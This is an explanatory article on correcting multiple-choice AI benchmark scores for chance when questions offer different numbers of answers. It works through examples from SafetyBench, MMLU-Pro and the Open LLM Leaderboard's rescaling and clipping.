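# Correcting for chance when AI benchmarks mix questions with different numbers of answers

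## What does a multiple-choice score mean, and what is its chance level?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to measure what an AI model can do. Many benchmarks are multiple-choice, meaning that the model has to pick the right answer to each question from a list. This format makes marking quick and leaves little room for dispute, but a model that guesses at random still gets some questions right, and it gets more right when the lists are shorter. It will get about half of true-or-false questions right and about a tenth of questions with ten answers. When a benchmark contains both kinds, luck contributes more to some questions than to others, which makes the overall score hard to interpret.

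The problem is much older than AI. Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow (2023), in *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, reviewed 258 sources on written exams and found 21 scoring rules, with the first correction for guessing dating from 1920. Exams whose questions offer different numbers of answers are awkward to score. For these, Kanzow et al. recommend scoring the different parts separately or adjusting the credit for each type of question.

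*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union, uses "evaluation" for what many researchers call a benchmark and "test item" for a single question. A question's option count, k, is the number of answers it offers.

### How a model gives its answer

A language model takes in a text and computes how probable each word or word fragment is as the next one. An evaluator can either let the model write an answer and look for the option's letter in it, or skip the writing and take the most probable option as the answer.

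*How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) describes two variants of the second way. In one, the evaluator lists the options in the prompt and compares the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D. In the other, called the "cloze" format, the prompt contains only the question, and the evaluator scores each full answer text separately and compares their probabilities. Because every extra word lowers the probability of an answer, evaluators often divide by length to keep short answers from having an advantage.

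Whether a benchmark scores option probabilities or written answers often depends on access to the model. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a set of three-option mathematics questions, uses option probabilities for models with public weights and written answers for closed models, whose probabilities outsiders cannot see. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday reasoning in over 100 languages, instead uses written answers for models trained to follow instructions and probabilities for the rest.

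These choices can change a score substantially. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, a 2023 Hugging Face post, compared three programs for scoring models on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions in 57 subjects. Meta's LLaMA-65B scored 63.7% when it had to write the letter of the answer and 48.8% when the program compared the probabilities of whole answers. GPT-NeoX-20B, a weaker model, scored 25.6% with the first method and 33.3% with the second. Guessing would score 25% on average, so GPT-NeoX-20B was about at chance with the first method and clearly above it with the second.

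The same thing happens with recent small models. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, compressed a 1.7-billion-parameter model to save memory and tested it on 2,000 questions that each pair a true answer with an invented one. After compression, accuracy rose by 9.8 points when they scored full answer texts but fell by 13.6 points when they scored answer letters. Correcting for chance will not resolve this disagreement, because the chance level is 50% under both methods.

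### Raw accuracy and the chance level

Raw accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly, with no correction. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 publication of the US standards agency, points out that people read this number both as performance on these particular questions and as an estimate of performance on the wider set of similar questions. Guessing affects both readings, and the second carries more uncertainty.

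The chance level is the average score a guesser would get over many attempts. If a question has k options, one of them correct, and the guesser picks uniformly at random, the chance level is 1/k, which is 50% for two options, 25% for four, and 10% for ten. A single run of guesses on a hundred four-option questions could easily give 21 or 29 correct answers instead of 25.

A chance level of 1/k assumes that the guesser always picks one of the options. Comparing the options' probabilities guarantees this. A model that writes its answer may produce something that matches no option. In an example from Hugging Face's post, the options were letters but the most probable next word was "Zygote". A guessing model that often produces such answers will score below 1/k.

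For a benchmark that mixes option counts, the chance level is the average of 1/k over all the questions, where k is the number of options a question offers. Dividing 1 by the average option count gives the wrong answer. Suppose that 50 questions offer two options and 50 offer ten. A guesser expects 25 correct answers from the first group and 5 from the second, so the chance level is 30 out of 100, or 30%. The average option count is 6, and 1/6 is 16.7%, which would be the chance level if every question had six options.

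The shortcut gives a chance level that is too low unless every question has the same number of options, because the average of 1/k is otherwise larger than 1 divided by the average k. This makes models look better than they are. In the example, a pure guesser would seem to beat chance by 13 points. The size of the error depends on how widely the option counts vary. Questions in *MUSEBENCH* (Fan, Seo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark on film and other arts, have four to eight options. If each count were equally common, the true chance level would be 17.7% and the shortcut would again give 16.7%, an error of only one point.

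Gabay, Maoz and colleagues (2025) calculated the chance level correctly in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Computer Science University Exams in Data Structures*. Their questions came from exams at Tel Aviv University and had varying numbers of answers. Averaging 1/k over the questions, where k is the number of answers, gave a chance level of 28%. Two small models from 2024 scored 21.9% and 31.0%, neither significantly above chance. Assuming the usual four answers per question would have put chance at 25%, and the second model would have appeared to be six points above chance instead of three.

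### From a score back to knowledge

To say how much of a score is luck, one needs some account of how a model answers. The simplest is the know-or-guess model. It assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses uniformly among all the options. If t is the share of questions whose answers it knows, it gets all of those right, plus 1/k of the rest:

p = t + (1 − t)/k

Here p is the raw accuracy to expect. Pink, Meisel and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification*, use the five-option version to simulate medical exams, where a candidate who knows half the answers can expect a raw score of 60%. For other option counts the formula gives:

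| Share known (t) | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 62.5% | 55% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 92.5% | 91% |

In the table, the option count affects scores less as the model knows more answers. The gap between the two-option and ten-option columns is 40 points for a model that knows nothing and 4 points for one that knows 90% of the answers. But the ratio between the two columns' error rates is the same in every row. At t = 0.9, for example, the model gets 5% wrong with two options and 9% wrong with ten. Anyone who compares strong models by error rate therefore still has to account for the option count.

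Both assumptions behind the formula are weak. The first is that there is no partial knowledge. Kanzow and colleagues report this as the main criticism of the 1920 correction, since students usually know something about a question even when they cannot answer it. A model that can always rule out two of four options, but never knows which of the other two is right, scores 50%. Under the know-or-guess assumption, that score means the model knows a third of the answers and guesses the rest, which is not what it does. A model can also score below a guesser if it has a firm misconception and chooses the same wrong answer every time.

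The other assumption is that guesses are uniform. Fan and colleagues looked at 28 models on 1,407 questions with five or more options. The first option was correct 15.9% of the time, but the models chose it 30.9% of the time. This preference barely changes the score expected from guessing, because someone who always picked the first option would score 15.9%, about what a uniform guesser would get on these questions. Favouring one position changes a guesser's expected score only if the correct answers are also unevenly distributed across positions. Guessing from hints in the wording of the options is a bigger problem, because it can beat 1/k without any knowledge of the subject.

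### Rescaling the score

If the know-or-guess model is roughly right, one can run it backwards. Write A for the raw accuracy and c for the chance level of a benchmark on which every question has the same option count. The share of wrong answers is 1 − A = (1 − t)(1 − c), and solving for t gives

t = (A − c)/(1 − c)

The result is the chance-corrected accuracy, which is 0 for a score at the chance level and 1 for a perfect score. Scores of 75% with two options, 62.5% with four and 55% with ten all become 0.5. Qian and colleagues use the same formula to put different tests on the same scale before averaging them, though they replace negative results with zero, which is called clipping.

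An old exam rule has the same effect in another form. On a question with k options, it gives one point for a right answer and subtracts 1/(k − 1) of a point for a wrong one. Kanzow and colleagues trace the rule to 1924. Of the 21 rules they compared, it is the only one for which the relationship between knowledge and score does not depend on the number of options.

You can use the formula without assuming that an AI model either knows an answer or guesses. Without that assumption, the corrected score is no longer the share of answers the model knows, but it still measures how far the model's score is along the range from chance level to a perfect score.

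On a single benchmark with one chance level, the correction cannot change the ranking. It only stretches the scale, so a lead of 5 points becomes 10 points with two options and about 5.6 with ten. Pink and colleagues found the same for exams: the same candidates pass under raw and corrected scoring if the pass mark is rescaled too. If the pass mark stays at 60%, a candidate needs to know half the answers under raw scoring and 60% of them under corrected scoring. The correction matters when somebody compares two benchmarks, holds a score against a fixed threshold or averages over questions with different numbers of options. When averaging, they can either correct the average once (pooled correction) or correct each question first (per-question correction).

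### Base rates, calibration and two kinds of average

A guesser's score can depend on base rates as well as the number of options. The base rate of an answer or label is how often it is correct. In *Gate AI* (2026), a security benchmark built from several datasets, attacks make up anywhere from 0% to 100% of a dataset, so a detector that always raises the alarm has an accuracy of 0% on some datasets and 100% on others.

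Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are right. Abbas and colleagues describe a common measure, expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups.

A benchmark's overall score can be an average over questions or over categories. Averaging over questions gives every question the same weight, so large categories affect the score most. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) criticizes totals on MMLU for this, since its subjects differ greatly in size. Averaging over categories takes the mean within each category and then averages those means, so every category has the same weight, however few questions it contains.

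In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, one category has 484 questions and another has 10. One more correct answer raises the large category's score by about 0.2 points and the small one's by 10. On this benchmark, the averaging method changes the overall result modestly. GPT-5.6-Sol scores 37.2% averaged over questions, 36.5% over 21 narrow categories and 35.1% over seven broad ones.

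The chance level must be calculated with the same weights as the score. If a benchmark has one category of 900 two-option questions and another of 100 ten-option questions, the expected score from random guessing is 46% when averaged over all questions but 30% when averaged over the two categories.

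## How do unequal chance levels mislead readers of an average?

Benchmark reports usually give an overall score and a score for each category, and readers use the category scores to judge what a model is good and bad at. These scores mislead them when the categories offer different numbers of answers. *SafetyBench* (Zhang, Lei et al., 2023) lists the chance level of every category next to its results, which makes the problem easy to see.

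"SafetyBench: Evaluating the Safety of Large Language Models" tests 25 language models on 11,435 multiple-choice questions, in Chinese and English, about seven kinds of safety. The first row of its results table shows that random guessing gets 36.7% of the questions right overall, but between 26.0% for Illegal Activities and 49.9% for Unfairness and Bias.

The range comes from how the questions were built. The bias questions use online comments that people had already labelled as biased or unbiased, and ask whether each comment shows bias, so they have two options. Many of the Offensiveness questions also have two options, because they ask whether a text is offensive or which of two comments is more toxic. The Illegal Activities questions came from exams or were written by ChatGPT, and could have up to four options.

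### What correction does to a model's profile

The table below shows English scores for one of the models, Google's flan-t5-xxl, corrected with (A − c)/(1 − c), where c is each category's chance level.

| Category | Chance level | Raw accuracy | Chance-corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | 49.5% | 79.2% | 58.8% |
| Illegal Activities | 26.0% | 78.2% | 70.5% |
| Mental Health | 28.0% | 77.9% | 69.3% |
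| Privacy and Property | 27.6% | 76.4% | 67.4% |
| Unfairness and Bias | 49.9% | 70.2% | 40.5% |
| Ethics and Morality | 36.4% | 69.5% | 52.0% |
| Physical Health | 34.5% | 67.0% | 49.6% |

By raw accuracy, the model does best on Offensiveness and worst on Physical Health. After correction for chance, Offensiveness drops to fourth, and the model does worst on Unfairness and Bias, by nine points. A developer who used the raw scores to decide what to fix first would have started with Physical Health instead of Unfairness and Bias.

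Baichuan2-chat-13B is a more extreme case. It scored 70.4% overall in English but 48.6% on bias, where random guessing would get 49.9%. Someone who skipped the first row of the table might think the model recognises bias about half the time, when the score gives no sign that it can recognise bias at all. Llama2-chat-13B also scored near chance on offensiveness, with 48.4% against a chance level of 49.5%. Still, a score at chance doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability. With five worked examples in the prompt, Baichuan2-chat-13B reached 63.8% on the bias questions.

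Correction can also make a known weakness look worse. Zhang and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 did relatively poorly on bias, scoring 79.4% in English, compared with 93.2% on Physical Health. Two-option questions raise scores through guessing, so the format can't explain the weakness. After correction, the two scores are 58.9% and 89.6%, and the gap grows from 14 points to 31.

Unequal chance levels also distort the gaps between models, because a two-option category compresses every lead. Zhang and colleagues observed that GPT-4's lead over other models was especially large in categories such as Physical Health and Ethics and Morality, and suggested that this shows which safety concerns need attention in the other models. In English, GPT-4 led gpt-3.5-turbo by 14.9 points on Ethics and Morality and by 12.3 on both Physical Health and bias. Correcting for chance raises the lead to 23.4 points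 on Ethics and Morality, 18.8 on Physical Health and 24.6 on bias, so bias, the two-option category, has the largest. On the Chinese questions, Physical Health and Ethics and Morality still have the two largest leads over gpt-3.5-turbo after correction.

A pooled correction leaves the overall ranking unchanged, but correcting each category before averaging can change it. On the English questions, internlm-chat-7B-v1.1 has a raw average of 74.9% over the seven categories and flan-t5-xxl has 74.1%, but after correction both have 58.3%. flan-t5-xxl catches up because it is the better model on both two-option categories, and dividing by 1 − c doubles the value of a point on the bias questions but adds only about a third to a point on Illegal Activities.

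### Recent results on the same benchmark

These models date from 2023 or earlier, and their scores are now useful only for showing the arithmetic. But researchers still use SafetyBench and report raw accuracy.

*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.3 Instant, then the default model for logged-out ChatGPT users, on 29 questions from each SafetyBench category and 198 questions from BBQ, a bias benchmark with three options per question. In tests through OpenAI's API, turning on web search lowered the model's accuracy from 88.5% to 80.6% on SafetyBench and from 81.9% to 77.8% on BBQ.

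The SafetyBench sample has equal numbers of questions from each category, which makes its expected chance level 36.0%. After correcting for chance, the drop on SafetyBench is 12.3 points instead of 7.9, and the drop on BBQ is about 6 instead of 4. Search still lowers the score about twice as much on SafetyBench as on BBQ, because their chance levels are close (36% and 33%). An uncorrected comparison is not very misleading in a case like this, but readers need to know the chance levels to tell.

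Encarnación and colleagues also describe most SafetyBench questions as binary, with some having up to four options, but the published chance level of 36.7% is too low for that. If more than half of the questions had two options and the rest had at most four, guessing would score above 37.5%. At most 47% of the questions can be binary.

The scoring does account for chance in one case. When a response matched none of the options, Encarnación and colleagues followed the original SafetyBench procedure and picked an option at random, so these responses score at the chance level on average instead of zero. This affected only 1.3% of the SafetyBench responses.

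Raw scores are more misleading when people compare them as ratios. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) uses SafetyBench accuracy as a "safety score" to measure how much safety a model loses when compressed to save memory. A fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 62.6 before compression and 60.1 after it with the paper's new method, so it seems to have kept 96% of its safety. If guessing earns 36.7, the part of the score above chance fell from 25.9 points to 23.4, so the model kept 90%. For the weakest method, which scored 57.2, correcting for chance lowers the share kept from 91% to 79%. The order of the methods stays the same, but the percentage losses are more than twice as large as those calculated from raw scores.

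*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) also studies compression and reports a raw accuracy of 76.5% for the uncompressed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. That is about 63% after correcting for chance.

### Is the corrected comparison fair?

SafetyBench's categories differ in subject as well as in option count, so its results can't show whether the correction puts two-option and four-option questions on the same scale. Testing that requires asking the same questions with different numbers of options.

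Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment for another purpose in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*. They took the ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and made versions with two, four, six and eight options by keeping the correct answer and drawing wrong ones at random. They then trained two small models from 2024 on each version, rewarding correct answers, and tested every trained model on 1,413 held-out questions in all five versions. The table shows the runs in which training and test questions had the same number of options, with chance-corrected values added.

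| Options | Llama-3.1-8B, raw | Llama-3.1-8B, corrected | Qwen2-7B, raw | Qwen2-7B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.3% | 60.5% | 77.6% | 55.2% |
| 4 | 70.0% | 59.9% | 65.2% | 53.5% |
| 6 | 64.1% | 56.9% | 57.5% | 49.0% |
| 8 | 60.9% | 55.3% | 52.1% | 45.3% |
| 10 | 58.6% | 54.0% | 50.1% | 44.5% |

Going from two options to ten lowers Llama-3.1-8B's raw accuracy by 21.7 points but its corrected accuracy by only 6.5. For Qwen2-7B, the drops are 27.5 and 10.7 points. Correcting for chance removes roughly two-thirds of the drop.

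The corrected columns slope downwards, whereas under the know-or-guess model they would be flat apart from noise. The likely reason is partial knowledge, since a question with ten options is more likely to include a wrong answer that the AI model can't rule out. Corrected scores are therefore still inflated on questions with few options. If this carries over to SafetyBench, flan-t5-xxl's 40.5% on bias is, if anything, too high, and its fall to last place isn't a result of correcting too much.

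### How the Open LLM Leaderboard rescaled its benchmarks

The Open LLM Leaderboard was a public ranking of models with downloadable weights, run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It is probably the best-documented attempt to correct an average for chance. The first version averaged raw scores, as a staff member confirmed to Abulaphia in *are benchmark scores normalised to a baseline?* The second version, from June 2024, rescaled each benchmark's scores before averaging them.

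Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* announced a new leaderboard that combined six benchmarks. MMLU-Pro, GPQA (very hard science questions with four options), MuSR (reasoning about long stories) and most of BBH (a set of 23 varied tasks) were multiple-choice. MATH (competition mathematics) and IFEval (following instructions) had no options to guess from. A guesser would get about 25% on GPQA and nothing on MATH, so a plain average would have mixed scores with different chance levels. Hugging Face therefore rescaled each benchmark so that random guessing scored 0 and the maximum was 100, then averaged the results.

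The announcement points out that this amounts to changing the weight of each benchmark. The algebra shows how. With m benchmarks, where A_b is a model's raw accuracy on benchmark b and c_b is the chance level, the corrected average is

(1/m) Σ (A_b − c_b)/(1 − c_b)

The subtracted term, c_b/(1 − c_b), is the same for every model, so it lowers all the averages equally and can't affect the ranking. Dividing by 1 − c_b can, because it makes a raw point count twice on a two-option benchmark, 1.33 times on a four-option one, 1.11 times on a ten-option one and once on MATH.

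These weights are right under the know-or-guess model, since a raw point on two-option questions represents twice as much knowledge as a point on open questions. But dividing by 1 − c magnifies random error as much as knowledge, so the benchmarks with the fewest options, whose scores already contain the most luck, gain the most influence over the ranking.

Rescaling also changed which benchmarks looked hardest. On raw averages, they were MATH and MMLU-Pro. After rescaling, they were MATH and GPQA, which fits GPQA's purpose better. GPQA had looked easier than it was because random guessing scores 25% on it, compared with 10% on MMLU-Pro. A raw score of 30% therefore becomes 6.7 on GPQA and 22.2 on MMLU-Pro.

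Readers also had to adjust to the new scale. Hugging Face reported that Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 4.92 on GPQA and its base model 19.67, and wondered whether fine-tuning had damaged the model's expert knowledge. The raw scores are about 28.7% and 39.8%, so the base model's score is about 1.4 times as high on the raw scale, compared with four times on the corrected one. The corrected scores describe the difference better because guessing explains most of the 28.7%, but anyone who compared them with raw GPQA scores from elsewhere would have badly underrated both models.

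### The announcement's example and clipping

The announcement uses a hypothetical example to show that rescaling can reverse a ranking. Two models take two benchmarks, one with open questions and one with two options per question. Model A scores 0 on the open questions and 52 on the two-option ones, for a raw average of 26. Model B scores 10 and 40, for a raw average of 25. After rescaling, according to the announcement, B wins with an average of 5 against almost 0 for A.

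The stated formula doesn't give this result. It turns 52 into 4 and 40 into −20, so A averages 2 and B averages −5, and A's lead grows from 1 point to 7. The order reverses only if negative scores are clipped to zero, which the announcement doesn't mention. In that case, B averages (10 + 0)/2 = 5 and A still averages 2.

In *Raw results to normalized results*, Ilyasch2 asked how to reproduce the leaderboard's published MuSR scores. A staff member explained that the leaderboard rescaled each of MuSR's three subtasks with its own chance level, clipped the results and then averaged them.

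The table shows how much this can matter for a real model. It applies the leaderboard's rule to the model's raw results on the three subtasks, which csabakecskemeti posted in *How the scores are calculated*.

| MuSR subtask | Raw accuracy | Assumed chance level | Corrected | Corrected and clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murder mysteries | 52.8% | 50.0% | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Object placement | 30.1% | 20.0% | 12.6 | 12.6 |
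| Team allocation | 22.0% | 33.3% | −17.0 | 0 |
| Average | 35.0% | 34.4% | 0.4 | 6.1 |

This model scores 35.0% overall, about the same as the 34.4% assumed for guessing, and its unclipped average of 0.4 reflects that. Clipping sets the below-chance subtask's score to zero and leaves the two above-chance scores unchanged, which raises the average to 6.1. The staff member who answered csabakecskemeti averaged the raw scores to get 0.3496 but described the result as an average of normalized scores.

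Clipping raises a guesser's expected corrected score above 0, because it turns negative scores into zeros and leaves positive ones unchanged. Without clipping, they would cancel out on average. When the errors are roughly normal, the bias is about 0.4 times the standard error of the corrected score. The standard errors in csabakecskemeti's post imply about 250 questions per subtask. For a subtask of that size with two options, the corrected score has a standard error of 6.3 points, so clipping gives a guesser 2.5 points on average. Averaged over the three subtasks, a pure guesser's expected MuSR score is just under 2, and four times as many questions would halve it.

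Even the leaderboard's staff seem to have overlooked the effect. In *Small models on MUSR benchmark*, a discussion of very small models with suspiciously high scores, a staff member argued that models choosing at random should score 0 because the leaderboard normalized its scores, so something else might be going on. There may well have been another cause, but clipping alone would keep random models above 0.

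Hugging Face had a reason to clip scores below chance. It called the 40 in its example an unlucky random score, and ranking guessers by their luck makes little sense. But whether 40 is bad luck depends on the number of questions. With 250 two-option questions, a guesser scores 40% or less about once in a thousand tries. The 22.0% on team allocation is almost four standard errors below chance, so the model was probably making a systematic mistake, which clipping hides. Averaging first and clipping only the final score would still keep negative numbers off the leaderboard, but it would distort the average much less because subtask scores above and below chance could offset each other.

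### Two wrong chance levels

The leaderboard rescaled MMLU-Pro scores as if every question had ten options. In *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense*, ekurtic found that only 83% of the questions do, and the other 17% have three to nine. Guo and colleagues describe the benchmark's 12,032 questions in the same way.

These figures are enough to put limits on the error. If all the shorter questions had nine options, the true chance level would be 0.83 × 1/10 + 0.17 × 1/9, or 10.2%. If they all had three, it would be 0.83 × 1/10 + 0.17 × 1/3, or 14.0%. The leaderboard's 10% was therefore too low by somewhere between 0.2 and 4 points, and every model's corrected score was a little too high. How much too high depends on the model:

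| Raw accuracy | Corrected with 10% | Corrected with 10.2% | Corrected with 14.0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18.6% | 9.6 | 9.4 | 5.4 |
| 50% | 44.4 | 44.3 | 41.9 |
| 90% | 88.9 | 88.9 | 88.4 |

The first row shows a real model, Llama-2-7b. In *Can't reproduce Open LLM Leaderboard v2 normalized scores*, schnell18 found a raw MMLU-Pro score of 18.61 for it, while the leaderboard showed 9.57. Correcting the raw score with a chance level of 10% gives exactly 9.57. In the worst case, over 40% of that corrected score came from using the wrong chance level. For a model with 90% raw accuracy, the error is at most half a point.

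The pattern follows from the formula for the corrected score, 1 − (1 − A)/(1 − c). The chance level, c, only scales the share of wrong answers, 1 − A, so an error in c has less effect on the score when a model makes fewer mistakes. Here the overstatement is at most 0.051 times the share of wrong answers. It couldn't change the order of models on MMLU-Pro. Because MMLU-Pro was one of six benchmarks, the overstatement added at most 0.7 points to Llama-2-7b's overall average of 8.72.

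The error for MuSR's object placement questions could be larger. In *Normalization for MuSR object placement*, recojt noted that these questions have between two and five options, and that the leaderboard's documentation gave a lower bound of 0.5. A staff member replied that the leaderboard used 1/5, on the assumption that every question had five options. That is the lowest chance level possible for this range. If the true average chance level were 30%, for example, a guesser would score 12.5 points on the subtask instead of zero. The 12.6 in csabakecskemeti's results, the best of the three subtasks, would then be almost the same as a guesser's score.

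Outsiders had trouble catching such mistakes because the leaderboard's code for correcting scores was private. The program that ran the benchmarks produced raw scores, and the leaderboard rescaled them only for display, as a staff member told chenxiaobooo in *Is the score computed by lm-eval-harness normalized?* People who ran the same program themselves got different numbers under the same benchmark names, and schnell18 had to work out parts of the procedure by trial and error with another user's help.

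Neither error report led to a documented fix. In the MMLU-Pro thread, the staff first defended the ten-option assumption as a practical way to stay consistent. They then agreed with ekurtic's proposal to correct for chance using each question's own number of options, and said the change could go into the next release. They were short of time and welcomed ekurtic's offer to help, but later closed the thread for inactivity. On object placement, the staff replied that they might make the value more precise in future.

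Hugging Face staff did correct other faults. According to *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*, they re-scored 3,751 submissions in February 2025 because their program had rejected correct MATH answers for their formatting. The average MATH score rose by 4.66 points, and some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking. The formatting fault did more harm than the wrong chance level for MMLU-Pro, which raised all scores predictably and barely affected strong models.

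A month later, in March 2025, burtenshaw announced the leaderboard's retirement in a post on Hugging Face, which now lists it as an archived project that evaluated over 11,000 models.

### Other composite scores

Other projects besides the leaderboard have also rescaled scores before averaging them. BIG-bench, a 2022 collection of more than 200 tasks, used a common scale on which 0 stood for poor performance, usually chance, and 100 for very good performance. The creators of each task chose which raw scores counted as 0 and 100, so a model could score below 0 or above 100. DataComp-LM, a 2024 project for comparing training datasets, uses the formula (A − c)/(1 − c) on each task, calls the result "centered accuracy" and averages it over tasks without clipping.

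More recent benchmarks vary in how they handle chance. Fan and colleagues, whose arts questions have four to eight options, correct each question separately. *FactoryBench* (2026), which tests how well models understand industrial machines, corrects each answer format before combining them. It gives the example of a model that scores 0.5 on two formats. In one, the model marks each of several statements true or false. Guessing earns 0.5 on these questions, so the corrected score is 0. On four-option questions, the corrected score is 0.33.

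*Evaluating LLMs Across Multi-Cognitive Levels* (2025) corrects for chance because it compares levels of medical skill tested in different formats. The lowest level uses multiple-choice questions, and the highest asks for an open-ended diagnosis that nobody could realistically guess. With raw accuracy, part of the drop in scores between these levels would have come from the loss of lucky guesses, and diagnosis would have looked harder relative to recall than it is.

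A benchmark can also subtract chance without dividing by 1 − c. *Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did this when checking 115 video benchmarks for shortcuts. It calculated chance from the number of options in each question and measured how far above chance a model could score without watching the video. A guesser then scores 0 on average in every format, but the maximum is still 50 points with two options and 90 with ten. The largest margin for a model given only the answer options was 63 points, which no two-option benchmark could reach. Ranking benchmarks by these margins therefore makes shortcuts look less serious where there are few options.

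The simplest approach is to publish the chance level and leave the score unchanged. *CogArena* (2026), a benchmark that puts AI agents through interactive psychology experiments, ran a script that presses random valid keys and scored it like any other agent. Over a hundred sessions, the script's composite score averaged 31.31. The script earns full marks on the first of three components because it always finishes the experiment, and it gets 0.159 and 0.184 on the other two.

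An agent with a composite of 60 is therefore about 42% of the way from random key-pressing to a perfect score. That figure holds only for the average, because the chance level varies between experiments. Some experiments have no second component, so *CogArena* divides that component's weight between the other two, which raises the random script's score. Readers need the chance level for each experiment to compare an agent's results across them, and *CogArena* provides these levels.

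## How should a score be corrected question by question?

There are three reasonable ways to correct a benchmark that mixes option counts, and they can disagree about which of two models is better.

Pooled correction rescales the overall accuracy once. If A is the raw accuracy and c is the average of 1/k over all the questions, the corrected score is

(A − c)/(1 − c)

Per-question correction rescales every result before averaging. Let x be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A question with k options then scores

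(x − 1/k)/(1 − 1/k)

and the benchmark's score is the average of these values over all the questions.

Grouped correction sorts the questions by number of options, k, and applies (A − 1/k)/(1 − 1/k) to the accuracy, A, within each group. It then takes the unweighted average of the corrected scores, so a group of 20 questions counts as much as a group of 2,000.

Suppose that two models take a benchmark with 50 two-option questions and 50 ten-option questions, where the chance level is 30%.

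| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Two-option questions right | 45 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| Ten-option questions right | 20 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Raw accuracy | 65% | 65% |
| Pooled correction | 50% | 50% |
| Per-question correction | 56.7% | 47.8% |
| Grouped correction | 56.7% | 47.8% |

The models tie on raw accuracy and after pooled correction, but per-question correction puts model A ahead by 8.9 points. Grouped correction gives the same lead here only because the two groups are the same size.

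Both models got 65 questions right, but B probably got more of them by luck. On two-option questions, a guesser is right as often as wrong, so A probably had about 5 lucky answers to go with its 5 wrong ones, and B about 15 to go with its 15. On ten-option questions, a guesser gets one right for every nine wrong, so A's 30 wrong answers imply about 3.3 lucky ones, and B's 20 imply about 2.2. Subtracting the lucky answers, about 8.3 for A and 17.2 for B, leaves A with 56.7 right and B with 47.8.

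### The old exam rule

Per-question correction is the exam rule from the 1920s in another notation. For a right answer, x is 1 and the fraction equals 1. For a wrong answer, x is 0 and the fraction is

−(1/k)/(1 − 1/k) = −1/(k − 1)

A wrong answer therefore costs a full point with two options, a third of a point with four and a ninth with ten.

Testing specialists call this correction formula scoring. Frary (1988) explains the reasoning in *NCME Instructional Module on Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests*. Someone who guesses on four-option questions gets about one right for every three wrong, so the examiner takes off one point for every three wrong answers. With R right answers, W wrong answers and C options per question, the score is R − W/(C − 1). In one of Frary's examples, a candidate takes a 50-question test with five options per question, gets 25 right and 12 wrong, and leaves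 the rest blank. The 12 wrong answers suggest 3 lucky guesses, so the score is 25 − 3 = 22.

That version of the formula works only if every question has the same number of options. If the number varies, the examiner has to mark each question separately, giving 1 for a right answer, −1/(C − 1) for a wrong one and 0 for a blank, and then add up the marks. According to Frary, this was impractical before computers, so formula-scored tests effectively had to use the same number of options throughout. Some people then wrongly concluded that all multiple-choice tests must do so.

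Much of the testing literature is sceptical of formula scoring, mainly because of how it affects people who may leave questions blank. In *A Logical Analysis of Guessing* (1966), Massengill and Shuford worked out the best strategies for candidates under six scoring procedures. Budescu and Bar-Hillel showed in *To Guess or Not to Guess* (1993) that for anyone who wants the highest expected score, answering is never worse than leaving a blank. They recommended counting only right answers, because formula scoring makes results depend on people's attitude to risk and on how well they judge their own uncertainty. In the later *Scoring and Keying Multiple Choice Tests*, Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Attali treat formula scoring as a case of irrational behaviour by highly intelligent professionals.

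Frary summarizes the research as showing no consistent advantage or disadvantage for formula scoring, with effects that are usually small. Direr found in *How to score a multiple choice test?* that the two methods have similar measurement errors and that both fall short of an efficient rule.

Little of this dispute applies to a model that answers every question, because it loses no points by leaving blanks and the evaluator can apply the penalty after the test. Frary also points out that when nobody leaves a blank, formula scores contain the same information as the number of right answers, but this is true only if every question has the same number of options. On a mixed benchmark, the penalty differs from question to question, so two models with the same number of right answers can get different scores, as A and B do.

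One of Frary's warnings does apply here. He calls "correction for guessing" a severe misnomer, because the corrected score does not estimate what someone would get on the same questions without answer options. People can recognise answers they could not have produced, or rule out some options and guess among the rest. No formula based only on option counts removes either effect.

### What each correction measures

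All three corrections are weighted averages of s, the chance-corrected accuracy on each group of questions with the same number of options. Per-question correction weights each group's s by n, the number of questions in the group, and grouped correction gives every group the same weight. Pooled correction weights each group's s by n(1 − 1/k), where k is the number of options. This is because A − c is the average of x − 1/k over all the questions, and x − 1/k adds up to n(1 − 1/k)s within a group. Dividing by 1 − c scales the weights so that they add up to 1. Pooled correction therefore gives a ten-option question a relative weight of 0.9 and a two-option question a relative weight of 0.5.

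Under the know-or-guess model, each group's s is an estimate of t, the share of answers the AI model knows in that group. If t is the same at every option count, all three corrections recover it, apart from random error, because each is a weighted average of the groups' s values. In the example, a model that knows half the answers in both groups would get, on average, 37.5 of the two-option questions and 27.5 of the ten-option questions right. Its raw accuracy would be 65%, the same as A's and B's, and all three corrections would give 50%.

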